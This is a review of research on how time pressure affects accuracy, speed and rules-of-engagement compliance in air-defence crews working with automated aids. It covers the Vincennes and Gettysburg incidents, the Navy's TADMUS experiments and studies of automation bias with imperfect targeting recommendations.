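# Threat tempo and decision quality under time pressure in human-automation teams: what the experiments show about accuracy, response time and compliance with rules of engagement

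## What tempo, decision quality and rule compliance mean

Threat tempo is the rate at which possible threats arrive and need a decision, such as the number of radar contacts in two minutes. Crews on warships, in air-defence batteries and in air operations centres work with automated systems that gather and sort sensor data and often recommend what to do. Researchers call a crew and its machines a human-automation team. A higher tempo leaves less time for each decision, and experimenters have studied how this affects decisions, mostly with simulated radar screens and target displays. They have often measured how accurately and quickly people decide, but seldom whether people follow the rules of engagement (ROE), the orders that state when, against whom and after what steps a force may use its weapons.

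### One air-defence decision, step by step

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, in the Red Sea, shot down an American F/A-18F fighter that was coming in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman. Both airmen ejected and survived. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile like those Houthi forces in Yemen were firing at the ships that night. About a minute later the crew fired at a second fighter, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

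A crew goes through much the same steps with any contact: detect it, identify it, warn it off if possible, decide, and then engage or hold fire. Machines do most of the detection. On a cruiser, radar returns go into Aegis, the Navy's automated command and weapons-control system, and each object appears on screen as a moving symbol called a track. That night a helicopter was landing on the Gettysburg, so the crew had to reduce the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the shots.

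Identification takes more judgement. A ship can send a coded query to an aircraft's transponder (the Identification Friend or Foe system, or IFF), and a datalink called Link 16 shares the positions of friendly forces. Both had been failing on the Gettysburg, and the watch team did not know that IFF was down. The two jets were labelled "unknown", and *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that the team also believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

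Experienced crews weigh such cues in a fairly fixed order. *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher's 2002 summary of studies with US Navy air-defence personnel, listed 18 cues, of which a person typically used 6 to 13. The six that counted most were the aircraft's origin, its IFF response, intelligence reports, its altitude, its distance from a commercial air lane and its radar signature. People began by guessing the type of aircraft, then checked the cues against what that type should do. When a cue did not fit, they kept the guess, and in about 36 per cent of such cases they explained the misfit. A crew that first guesses "incoming missile" may therefore be slow to change its mind.

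The warning is usually a radio call telling the aircraft to turn away. Crews don't radio cruise missiles, so a crew that mistakes a jet for a missile skips the step most likely to expose the mistake.

The rules of engagement apply most directly to the next step, the decision. The US standing rules date from 2005, and the Department of Defense (2023) released them with parts withheld. Under them, a unit commander always has the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or "demonstrated hostile intent". The rules are permissive, so commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a higher authority has restricted it, and they may add limits of their own. US Air Force doctrine also treats the right of self-defence as inherent in all rules of engagement. The decision can therefore depend heavily on what demonstrates intent. In March 2026 a Kuwaiti pilot reportedly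 shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake during an Iranian drone attack. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* quotes a former US Air Force pilot as saying, "If they're just flying, that's not hostile intent."

Engagements are fast, but a crew can still stop firing. In the Gettysburg case, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report, according to Marine Corps Times.

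*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses an established scheme of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function fully, partly or not at all. A decision aid offers information or a recommendation and leaves the choice to a person.

Investigators concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong on the information available to the Gettysburg's commanding officer. Tempo played some part, since the Houthi attack came earlier than the crew expected. But *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), the Navy's own summary, stresses too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group. Because these problems and faulty equipment were also present,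 no one can tell from this one incident how much the pace contributed. An experiment can hold equipment and training constant and change only the pace.

### Four things that "busy" can mean

A missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers 100 nautical miles in about three minutes. A crew that detects it at that distance has to complete every step above in that time. The crew is under time pressure, meaning it has less time for a decision than it would take if unhurried. This is true even if the missile is the only track on the screen, when threat tempo is as low as it can be without being zero.

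Suppose an operator has to label 200 stored tracks during a shift, with no deadline on any of them. The task load, meaning the number of tasks in a fixed period, is high, but the operator can still spend longer on a difficult track. Time pressure begins only when the tasks no longer fit comfortably into the shift. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017), in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, point out that experimenters can limit the time for each task or for a whole set. A limit on the set lets people divide their time among the tasks, and in one experiment in their review, participants gave more time to the harder problems. A limit on each task prevents this. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann also cite studies in which people who only believed they were short of time behaved differently.

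Workload is the mental effort a task demands of a person, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. The same 200 tracks can exhaust a novice but leave a veteran bored. Workload can also rise without more threats. Liebhaber and Feher's air-defence teams had to watch their own aircraft and weapons, listen to several voice channels and prepare reports, in a room with more than 20 consoles and up to eight interface formats. A study that adds such side duties raises workload without changing the threat tempo, so its findings may not apply to a raid.

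### Being right, being quick, keeping the rule

Accuracy covers two kinds of error. A missed threat can kill the crew, while a wrongful engagement kills somebody else. US Navy crews made both errors, failing to recognise an attack on USS Stark in 1987 and shooting down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 from USS Vincennes in 1988. A single percentage of correct answers does not distinguish between these errors. If 95 of 100 tracks are harmless, a person who never calls anything hostile scores 95 per cent and misses every threat. It therefore helps to have both the true positive rate, which is the share of hostile objects that people correctly call hostile, and the false positive rate, which is the share of non-hostile objects that they wrongly call hostile.

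In some experiments the participants decide when to answer, so response time is a result. In others the experimenter cuts them off after, say, five seconds, so response time is a condition of the test and its effects show up in the errors. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann call these endogenous and exogenous response time. A faster average is not necessarily better. If another twenty seconds of radar data would settle what an object is, and the crew has that time, answering at once gains nothing.

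Rule compliance means doing what the rules of engagement require, whether or not the decision is accurate. For example, a ship's orders might require two radio warnings before the crew fires on an approaching aircraft. A crew that sends both, hears nothing and fires has complied, even if the aircraft turns out to be an airliner with a dead radio. A crew that skips the warnings and destroys a real attacker has picked the right target but broken the rule.

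Rules that permit force also leave room to withhold it. In Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004, the American squad leader Nick Ellison came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic, and ordered the soldiers to hold fire. Military Times reports that the men were celebrating their brother's wedding. If the squad had fired, it could probably have pointed to a hostile act, so both choices might well have received the same score for rule compliance alone.

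Papers on automation often use "compliance" to mean acting on an automated recommendation, whether or not it is right. "Following the aid" is a clearer term because it can't be confused with obeying the rules. If orders require a crew to confirm a target from a source other than the aid, an operator who fires on the aid's label alone has followed the aid but broken the rule.

### What haste does to a decision

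When skill and information stay the same, faster decisions tend to contain more errors. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. It can be pictured as a curve of accuracy against time, along which a person picks a point. Training or a good decision aid can shift the whole curve, so people may become both faster and more accurate. An experiment that introduces an aid and a deadline together, with no group that gets only one of them, therefore cannot show what effect the deadline had.

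Time pressure can worsen decisions by reducing the evidence people use. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann, reviewing laboratory work, write that people under time pressure take in less information, take it in faster, and look at only a selected part of it. Psychologists model such choices as a process in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a set amount and then answers. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, note that this amount may fall when time is short.

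Time pressure can make people collect less evidence before answering, or it can make them readier to say "hostile" on the same evidence. On the second effect, Neerincx and colleagues report that people under rising time demands may attend selectively to threatening information. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann add that hurried people fall back on prior beliefs, and they cite an experiment in which judgements about whether a suspect held a weapon showed more racial bias under time pressure. Both papers review other people's studies, and Neerincx and colleagues also stress that experts often develop quick rules of thumb that work well. The two effects are easy to confuse because writers use "threshold" both for how much evidence a person collects before answering and for how threatening the evidence must look before the answer is "hostile".

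A calculation with the standard model of detection shows why it is useful to separate them. Suppose the crew's impression of how threatening each track is can be scored on a scale. Hostile tracks score two standard deviations higher on average than other tracks, but the scores overlap. The crew calls every track above a cut-off hostile. The figures are illustrative and come from the model, not from an experiment.

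| Crew | Hostile tracks called hostile | Harmless tracks called hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Unhurried, cut-off halfway between the averages | 84% | 16% |
| Hurried, with poorer evidence (averages only one standard deviation apart), cut-off halfway | 69% | 31% |
| Hurried, with the original evidence but a lower cut-off | 93% | 31% |

Both hurried crews wrongly call 31 per cent of the harmless tracks hostile, so they look the same on wrongful engagements alone. The crew with poorer evidence also misses almost a third of the real threats and would benefit from getting information sooner, whereas the crew with the low cut-off misses only 7 per cent and has in effect traded other people's safety for its own. A low cut-off can still be a sensible policy, even with unlimited time, if one missed missile would sink the ship. Rules of engagement exist partly to settle how low it should be.

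### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a human in the loop engages a target only after a person approves, while a system with a human on the loop engages unless a person stops it. Given plenty of time, the two can produce identical results, because a careful operator approves the good engagements in the first and vetoes the bad ones in the second.

Time pressure pushes errors in opposite directions depending on whether the operator is in the loop or on the loop, at least when a hurried operator freezes. Suppose the operator needs thirty seconds to check a track and has twenty. If an operator in the loop does nothing, the weapon does not fire, and if the track is hostile, the threat is missed. If an operator on the loop does nothing, the weapon fires, and if the track is a friendly jet, the engagement is wrongful. An operator in the loop who copes by approving everything ends up close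 to the on-the-loop result, except that a human has formally approved each engagement.

Douer and Meyer write that US policy at the time allowed supervised (on-the-loop) autonomous weapons to select and engage targets only in local defence, for example of ships and land bases. Deadlines are shortest in those settings. Douer and Meyer also argue that putting a person in the loop does not guarantee that person a meaningful role, particularly when everything the operator knows comes from automated functions that the operator cannot check. Their mathematical model measures how much a person's choices affect the outcome, and the effect is often small even when the person formally holds major functions. They note that the model leaves out time. Neerincx and colleagues, who focus on time, argue that control depends on who makes a decision, when it is made and how long people have to make it.

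### Why the question is pressing in 2026

On 16 September 2026, witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university testified in the US House of Representatives on military AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's official notice, lists the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions among its concerns. Much of the testimony was about time. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and doubted that one person supervising several systems could catch a wrong recommendation before it did harm. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she told the commission, according to Military Times. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, warned against blaming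 AI for everything, since it can also help to verify intelligence and to decide which incoming drones and missiles to deal with first.

*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Just Security, 2026) notes that in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran that began in February, US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets, ten times as many as they could process before they had Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI-enabled targeting platform. These were planned strikes, so the time pressure came from the volume of work and commanders' wish for speed. An air-defence crew has less choice about how fast to decide, because its target may be flying towards it.

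Senators introduced several bills on military AI in May and June, and nearly all of them require some form of human control. The bills don't specify how much time an operator needs for that control to work, as proposals for a minimum decision time would. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, were still suggesting what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. Mysyshyn had asked in September for tests of such systems under realistic time pressure, including whether operators can interrupt them.

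## Warship crews in simulated air defence: the US Navy's research on decisions under stress

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking Iranian fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. A year earlier, the crew of USS Stark had failed to treat an attacking aircraft as a threat. The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which ran for most of the 1990s. Its researchers put naval officers in front of simulated radar screens, gave them rules of engagement, and recorded whether they took the steps those rules required.

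### What the ship recorded and what the crew believed

Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, put the time available to the Vincennes crew at three minutes and 40 seconds. In that time the operators had to interpret the sensor data and the captain had to judge their reports. Five people, each looking at a separate display in the combat information centre (the room from which a crew fights the ship), reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might. Data tapes from the ship's Aegis system later showed that it had been climbing.

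So the automated system had the correct information while the crew believed the opposite. This was partly because the consoles showed only the current altitude, so an operator who wanted to know whether an aircraft was climbing had to remember the earlier figure and subtract. That is easy for one contact, but an officer in a busy centre may cycle through three or four contacts a minute, each with up to a dozen items of data, and has to remember the earlier figures for all of them.

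Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led an official investigation, concluded that stress, fixation on the task and "an unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. That fits Liebhaber and Feher's finding that air-defence personnel tend to keep their first guess when a cue contradicts it. The critic W. P. Gruner argued in 1990 that the crew had no time to confirm or deny the information the system gave them, but more time would have helped only if someone had used it to check the altitude again.

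### Six personal computers and a Gulf full of traffic

*Decision Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams* (Hutchins and Duffy, 1992) describes the simulator, which the Navy adapted from an existing trainer for anti-submarine crews. Six linked personal computers simulated consoles on an Aegis cruiser. Two were for the decision makers, the commanding officer and the tactical action officer. The other four were for an air warfare coordinator, a tactical information coordinator, an identification supervisor and an electronic warfare supervisor, who identifies aircraft and ships by their radar emissions. Staff played everyone else the crew might call, including the battle group commander, a Saudi fighter controller and foreign pilots.

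The scenarios took place in the Persian Gulf, where friendly and hostile countries lie close together and several of them fly the same Western aircraft, so crews could not tell from an aircraft's type which country it belonged to. In each scenario, one or more aircraft of uncertain origin approached the ship, or another ship it was protecting, and did not respond to warnings. The researchers deliberately left the endings open. Usually the aircraft flew away, as most aircraft that harass warships do. In some cases a contact met the criteria for engagement but the right response was to hold fire, so Hutchins and Duffy did not count "kills" as a measure of success.

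Before each session, the crews read the rules of engagement, the political background and the ship's mission. The rules called for three increasingly urgent levels of radio warning. Crews also had to notice changes in a contact's movement or IFF signal and agree with nearby friendly ships on how to respond to threats. Other identification steps included illuminating the contact with a fire-control radar.

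Johnston, Paris and Smith explain in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that a crew had to verify that an inbound aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it. This rule added time pressure because, in narrow waters, an aircraft may be able to launch a missile before it leaves that airspace. Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that a ship is 30 nautical miles off a coast and a fighter approaches at 600 knots, or ten miles a minute, with a missile it can launch from 38 miles. Territorial airspace ends 12 miles from the coast, so the crew may first warn the fighter when it is 18 miles from the ship. By then it has been able to fire for two minutes, and it will be overhead in less than two more. Johnston and colleagues add that inexperienced officers often mishandled such situations.

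The programme's evidence on tempo is weaker. Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, state that they manipulated workload and ambiguity. By workload they meant the number of contacts in the scenario, including background traffic, contacts of interest and critical contacts of interest. In the Gulf, 120 to 180 background contacts at one time was not unusual. This measure comes close to task load as defined earlier. Running the same scenario with few contacts and then with many would have varied tempo, but the published error counts contain no such comparison. In the later baseline test, the scenarios lasted about 25 minutes and held 11 to 14 contacts of interest, or roughly one every two minutes, and the officers often had to deal with several at once, so even the scenarios with the fewest contacts were busy. One of the programme's training experiments did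 compare high-stress with low-stress scenarios, and it found no conclusive evidence that the level of stress affected crew performance. That experiment does not test tempo either, because stress in these scenarios came from ambiguity as well as pace.

### Late warnings, missing warnings and the wrong track number

Hutchins and Kowalski ran ten crews through three scenarios each. A naval expert watched every run and then reviewed the crew's mistakes with them, as Navy trainers do at sea. The tally below comes from those reviews. Its rows add up to 147 errors, about five per run, though the printed total is 148.

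| Error | Times noted |
|---|---|
| Lost the overall tactical picture | 33 |
| Did not act on a report from within the team | 21 |
| Slow to detect or respond to a contact of interest | 15 |
| Slow to take a contact "under close control" | 12 |
| Did not inform higher command | 11 |
| Did not use decoys or jamming | 11 |
| Gave a standard warning late | 10 |
| Did not take the response the rules of engagement called for | 9 |
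| Did not use reported sensor data or an intelligence message | 8 |
| Did not clear clutter from the display | 7 |
| Did not verify a reported track | 6 |
| Gave a warning too early or at the wrong level | 4 |

At least 23 of these errors, about one in six, broke a rule about warnings or required responses. Some warnings went out at the wrong level because the officer ordering them did not specify it. In other cases, the officer specified the level but the coordinator on the radio misheard. Many of the other errors came from people losing track of information. In one scenario, a crew several times confused the track number of a neutral aircraft with that of an aircraft it had declared hostile, both when passing information and when ordering action.

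The tally can't show which conditions caused the errors. It covers five scenarios and each crew ran three, so the crews did not all face the same problems. Crews lost the tactical picture 18 times in one scenario, more than in the other four combined. Hutchins and Kowalski also saw signs that crews improved from one scenario to the next, partly because they were still learning the consoles. And since the support staff varied widely in skill, a slow identification supervisor could make a good captain look bad.

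The next test fixed some of these problems. Hutchins and colleagues tested six pairs of active-duty officers, each pair made up of a commanding officer and a tactical action officer. Trained Navy personnel filled the other four seats and played the same parts every time. Each pair worked through four scenarios. The researchers recorded and transcribed every word, then searched the transcripts for tactically significant errors, meaning those that could cause deaths or serious political embarrassment. They found 14 on average, ranging from nine to 22.

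They do not make clear whether that is 14 for each pair in total or 14 in each scenario, but their other figures suggest 14 in each scenario. Two wrongful engagements made up 3 per cent of the errors in which officers lost awareness of the situation, so there must have been about 65 errors of that kind. Hutchins and colleagues write that most errors were of other kinds, which could not be true if six pairs had made 14 errors each, or only 84 in all. If the figure is for each scenario, then close reading of the transcripts found nearly three times as many errors per run as the expert observers had noted in the first study. Crews and scenarios differed between the two studies, but the method of counting probably accounts for part of the difference.

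On average, the officers performed half of the actions that the rules of engagement required. Most of the errors were omissions, such as not giving a warning, or not taking a defensive step when two aircraft had come within the specified limit. The officers also sometimes acted against the rules. Of the errors that involved a loss of awareness, 29 per cent were improper warnings, mostly to aircraft still in their own airspace or at the wrong level. Some officers told the battle group commander that they had taken steps they had not taken.

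Both wrongful engagements were against Mirage F-1 fighters. Hutchins and colleagues counted them as errors because in one case the officers had not identified the aircraft and in the other they had neither warned nor illuminated it. This classification did not depend on whether shooting down the aircraft was the right decision, which was often impossible to determine in the open-ended scenarios.

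Hutchins and colleagues attributed most of the omissions to pace and load. With so many contacts, the officers could not remember which aircraft they had warned, how each had responded and what was due next. This is plausible, and the transcripts contain many examples of forgetting. But no pair faced a slow scenario, so we cannot tell how many of the required steps the same officers would have skipped with more time. Inexperience may also have contributed, since they had received only about an hour and a half of orientation and training on the consoles, and some officers may have left out a warning on purpose.

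Scoring the crews was difficult throughout. Hutchins and Kowalski give the example of turning the ship to see whether an approaching aircraft turns with it, which would reveal a lot about the pilot's intentions. Only one of their ten crews tried it. Hutchins and Kowalski thought it a very good idea, but also thought a crew could not fairly be marked down for not doing it. In the six-pair study, three naval experts agreed closely in ranking the error counts (a coefficient of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). This supports the order of the rankings but does not establish that the experts counted the same number of errors, since a strict judge and a lenient one can produce identical rankings.

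### A display designed around the errors

The researchers then built a display to prevent these errors, based on how officers already decide. An earlier analysis of 14 real incidents on Aegis cruisers had identified 183 decisions. In 103 of them the officers were working out what was going on, and about 87 per cent of the time they did this by matching what they saw to something familiar. In the rest of those 103, they built a story to explain the facts. When choosing an action, they compared several options in only 5 per cent of cases. A system that laid out options and calculated the best one would have been of little use to these officers, especially with only three minutes to decide.

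Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe six modules on a single screen. The top half is for quick decisions about one contact:

- *Track summary* gives the contact's position, course, speed and altitude in a clean layout, along with the system's own assessment of threat or non-threat.
- *Track history* draws the contact's path by range and altitude, and marks how far its missiles could reach and how far the ship's could. An officer can see at a glance that an aircraft is climbing, which is what the Vincennes crew got wrong.
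- *Response manager* is for the omissions. It lists the actions that the rules of engagement or the ship's battle orders call for, each as a bar on a scale of distance that runs from the earliest useful moment to the latest. A pointer moves along the scale as the contact closes in.

The lower half is for slower thinking and for the other contacts:

- *Basis for assessment* sets out the evidence for and against the system's judgement and lists what the officer must assume to accept it. The researchers had reason to want this, because a study of naval air-defence personnel had found a strong confirmation bias, the habit of noticing what fits one's first idea.
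- *Comparison to normal values* marks each of eight characteristics as a fit or a misfit with the typical values for a threat and for a harmless aircraft.
- *Track priority list and alerts* ranks the contacts by urgency, so that an officer absorbed in one of them can see that another needs attention.

The designers chose not to automate more. Their display was mostly a "status" display, which shows people what is going on, rather than a "command" display, which tells them what to do. Rummel (1995), in *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, had interviewed experienced officers about early versions, and they wanted to see the raw data before a decision to engage. The response manager is the part closest to a command display. Hutchins and colleagues worried that it might encourage a "checklist mentality", and they meant it to work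 more like an assistant who keeps track of what is due.

### Eight crews with and without it

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*, tested the prototype with eight expert crews. Each crew ran two scenarios with existing displays alone and two with the prototype added, in an order that varied across crews so that practice would not favour either setup. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with a very high number of contacts in a short time, many of them ambiguous. As in the earlier tests, there was no slower version for comparison, so the experiment measures the display's effect on crews under time pressure but not the effect of time pressure itself.

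An observer asked the officers at set moments which contacts mattered most, and the researchers compared their answers with those of five independent experts. Officers using the prototype named significantly more of the critical contacts early in the scenario and midway through. The difference had disappeared by the late check, perhaps because the dangerous aircraft had become obvious to everyone. The result concerns speed as well as accuracy, because an officer who spots the right aircraft ten minutes earlier has more ways to deal with it.

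The findings on rule compliance are mixed. Experts scored whether the crews warned threatening aircraft, illuminated them and took defensive action at the times the rules required. Crews with the prototype were significantly more likely to take defensive action in time against an imminent threat, but they gave no more of the required warnings and illuminated no more aircraft than before.

Morrison and colleagues report an explanation from several of the experts, who said that warning an aircraft or pointing a radar at it is provocative and that a captain with a clear picture of the situation may sensibly put it off. This may well be true, since a crew that knows an aircraft is harmless gains nothing by threatening it. But the six-pair study had counted a missing warning as a failure to follow the rules of engagement, and that was a large part of the case for building the display. If warnings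 are at the captain's discretion, some of those omissions were good judgement, and the finding that officers did only half of what the rules required looks less alarming. If warnings are mandatory, the display failed to fix one of the main problems it was built for.

There is also a more mundane possibility. The version of the response manager that the crews used did not show which actions they had already taken or how the aircraft had responded. The crew members' messages support this. About a fifth of their communications were clarifications, and with the prototype a smaller share of these concerned a contact's speed, altitude, radar emissions or identity. Questions about where a contact was on the map and whether it had answered a warning were as common as without it. An officer who can't see what has been done has to ask or remember, which is the problem the response manager was meant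 to solve.

The crews liked the system. Observers who checked once a minute found the two senior officers looking at it 66 per cent of the time, and the officers rated its usefulness at almost six out of seven. They disliked the comparison to normal values, and the designers dropped it from the next version. That version, which came eight years after Flight 655, also had an arrow next to the altitude figure to show whether a contact was climbing or descending.

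The test's best feature is that every crew worked under both conditions, so a crew's general ability cannot explain the difference. The officers also knew the existing displays from years at sea and had only a short training session on the new system, which should have counted against the prototype. However, the officers knew when they were using it, and Morrison and colleagues do not say whether the experts who scored the actions knew too. With eight crews, the test could easily have missed a modest improvement in warnings. The researchers couldn't test the modules separately, so nobody knows which helped. They also did not deliberately make the system's threat assessments wrong, as later experimenters have done with other aids.

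### Training and display together

The programme's last experiment combined the display with its training methods. Johnston, Fiore and colleagues (2002), in *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision*, report results from 96 officers on a Navy course, who averaged nearly ten years of service and formed 16 crews of six. Eight crews used the ordinary simulator consoles. In the other eight, the commanding officer and the tactical action officer had the new display, and the whole crew took courses in decision making and teamwork and learned to review their own performance, using the display for replay. All the crews then ran four 30-minute Gulf scenarios.

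Johnston and colleagues acknowledged in 1999, while the experiment was still under way, that getting raters to agree had been a major challenge. Scoring improved after the team rewrote the criteria and retrained the raters. Two raters, who worked from transcripts and did not know which crews had the training and display, agreed on 97 per cent of judgements on average. They scored whether each crew took the right steps, from detecting an aircraft to warning it and covering it with weapons, and whether it took them on time.

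The comparison between the groups was less well controlled. The researchers could not assign officers to the two groups at random, and the trained crews spent two days on the exercise while the others spent one. Any difference between the groups might come from the courses, the display, the extra practice or the extra attention. Five crews had used the display without the training in 1998, but only to rehearse the procedure.

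Trained crews exchanged information better, communicated more clearly and showed more leadership, according to a rater who also did not know which crews had been trained. Johnston and colleagues assessed decisions using "team decision efficiency", which is the crew's performance minus each member's reported workload, with both on a common scale, divided by the square root of two. A positive score means performance was high for the effort people felt they were making. The two senior officers averaged 0.20 in trained crews and −0.32 in the others. Scores for the four supporting members, who did not have the display, differed little (−0.05 and 0.08).

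Johnston and colleagues take this to mean that the display helped those who used it. It did make the job feel easier for them, which is worth something, but that is no evidence that they decided better. All six members of a crew share the same performance score, so if the senior officers gained more than the rest of their own crew, the extra gain can only have come from workload.

The comparison of prompt and late actions is more informative, because workload enters both scores equally and cancels out. The two groups scored nearly the same on prompt actions (0.01 for trained crews and −0.05 for the others). The gap was much wider on correct actions taken late (0.14 against −0.18), and widest for planning and carrying out a response, the stage that includes warnings. The evidence for a difference between late and prompt actions is statistically weak except at that stage. Johnston and colleagues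 suggest that the trained crews were more deliberate, taking longer and doing better. Another reading is that they eventually did things that the other crews never did.

An earlier analysis of the same experiment also found that training and display together improved decisions. But neither reading of the later scores suggests that crews became much quicker. A late warning can still save an airliner if nobody has fired yet, but a late defence against a missile may be useless.

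## Targeting aids that are sometimes wrong

The Navy's researchers never gave their crews bad advice on purpose, but other researchers had already begun doing this in their own experiments. These experiments use tasks far simpler than the work in a cruiser's combat information centre. One person, usually a young volunteer, sits at one screen and has a few seconds for each choice. This simplicity lets the researchers know the right answer every time and count the errors that the aid caused.

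### Picking a target in ten seconds

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman published the main experiment of this kind in 2007. The screen showed a map with enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery units and a headquarters. The participant had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to engage it. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes the four aids used in the experiment. One organised information by listing possible pairings of friendly and enemy units with the distances for each, and left the choice to the person. The other three made recommendations: a ranked list of every pairing, the best three pairings, or only the best one. The aids were right 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in another.

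When the advice was right, the aids made people more accurate. The recommending aids helped more than the information list, and the aid that named a single pairing helped most. People also decided significantly faster with the recommending aids. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell steeply with all three recommending aids, even the ranked list, but not with the information list. It fell further when the aids were right 80 per cent of the time than when they were right 60 per cent. People had less reason to check the more reliable aids, so they missed more of the rare errors.

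Crocoll and Coury found a similar pattern in 1990, in a simulated air-defence task in which people identified and engaged targets. Their aid gave either information about a target's status or a recommendation about its identity, and its mistakes hurt performance more when it gave a recommendation. Rovira and colleagues added the three strengths of recommendation and the two levels of reliability.

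*Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues, 2012), a later study with the same task, gives a better idea of how much an aid's errors reduce accuracy. It tested 100 adults aged 18 to 28, who had ten seconds for each choice. The aid recommended a single pairing, and participants could check it by clicking a button to see the distances behind it. They chose correctly 83 per cent of the time without an aid, 94 per cent with an aid that was always right, and 89 per cent with one that was right 80 per cent of the time.

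The overall average of 89 per cent understates the harm done by bad advice. If people did as well on the rounds with good advice as they had when the aid was always right, they must have got only about 69 per cent of the rounds with bad advice right, well below what they managed alone. The difference between good-advice and bad-advice rounds had a partial eta squared of 0.62, a measure of effect size on which 0.14 conventionally counts as large. Psychologists call the underlying tendency automation bias, which means accepting an automated aid's recommendation, or its silence, when available evidence shows that it is wrong.

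People were also slower on the rounds with bad advice (partial eta squared 0.54). Anyone who always followed the aid's recommendation without checking it would have taken the same time on both kinds of round, so at least some participants must sometimes have noticed a problem. The researchers had chosen the 100 participants from a pool of 795 so that half had one genetic profile and half had another, because they expected the difference to affect decision making. The two groups did equally well with good advice, but with bad advice the group that checked the aid's recommendations more often did better.

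The order of the conditions complicates these results, because everyone worked alone first, then with the perfect aid, then with the flawed one. Practice may therefore explain part of the gain over working alone. Giving people 50 rounds of perfect advice just before the errors began was also likely to teach them to stop checking it, although the researchers warned them that the aid was not perfectly reliable.

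The task had rules that resemble simple rules of engagement. Only artillery could engage, the enemy had to be within 20 kilometres, and the closest unit had priority. The score recorded only whether the participant found the one correct pairing, so ordering a unit to fire at a target out of range, which breaks a rule, was scored the same as choosing the second-closest unit that was allowed to fire. These experiments therefore measured accuracy and response time, but did not measure rule compliance separately from accuracy.

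### What a recommendation hides

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo explain the difference between the aids by the work each leaves to the user. An information aid doesn't rate the options, so the user still has to weigh them and keeps looking at the raw data. A recommending aid weighs the options for the user, who may stop looking at the data and stop thinking of options the aid hasn't offered. A user who does so has nothing to check the aid against on rounds when it is wrong.

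They conclude that designers can automate the gathering and analysis of information to a very high level, but should automate decisions only moderately unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Fielded systems have not always followed this advice. They give the example of THAAD, the US Army's system for intercepting ballistic missiles, which automates the choice of action to a fairly high level and leaves a human in control of carrying it out.

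The drawback of this advice is that the information list also helped less when it was right. Which aid is better overall depends on how often it errs and how serious the errors are. In the 2012 study, people did better with the flawed aid than alone, which would be reason enough to use it if every error were equally serious. But the laboratory errors fell at random on one choice in five, whereas errors in combat will tend to cluster when a sensor fails, as IFF did aboard the Gettysburg, or when the enemy does something new.

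An information list also takes time to use, so its advantage could shrink when time is short. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other medical providers limited time to decide whether the injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The providers worked without AI support, with an AI summary of the patient's information, or with the summary and a recommendation.

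Providers were more likely to be right with the summary and recommendation than with no support, even though some of the recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not significantly improve their accuracy, and neither form of support slowed them down. The two forms of support did not differ significantly from each other, so these results do not show that the recommendation was the useful part. The recommendation also appeared only at the end of each case, when many providers had already made up their minds.

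Later work has confirmed part of the older finding. The 2012 study also found that bad advice lowered accuracy, in a much larger group than most such studies use. The medical experiment supports the idea that imperfect recommendations can help on average, but it doesn't confirm that organising information is the safer form of help when time is short.

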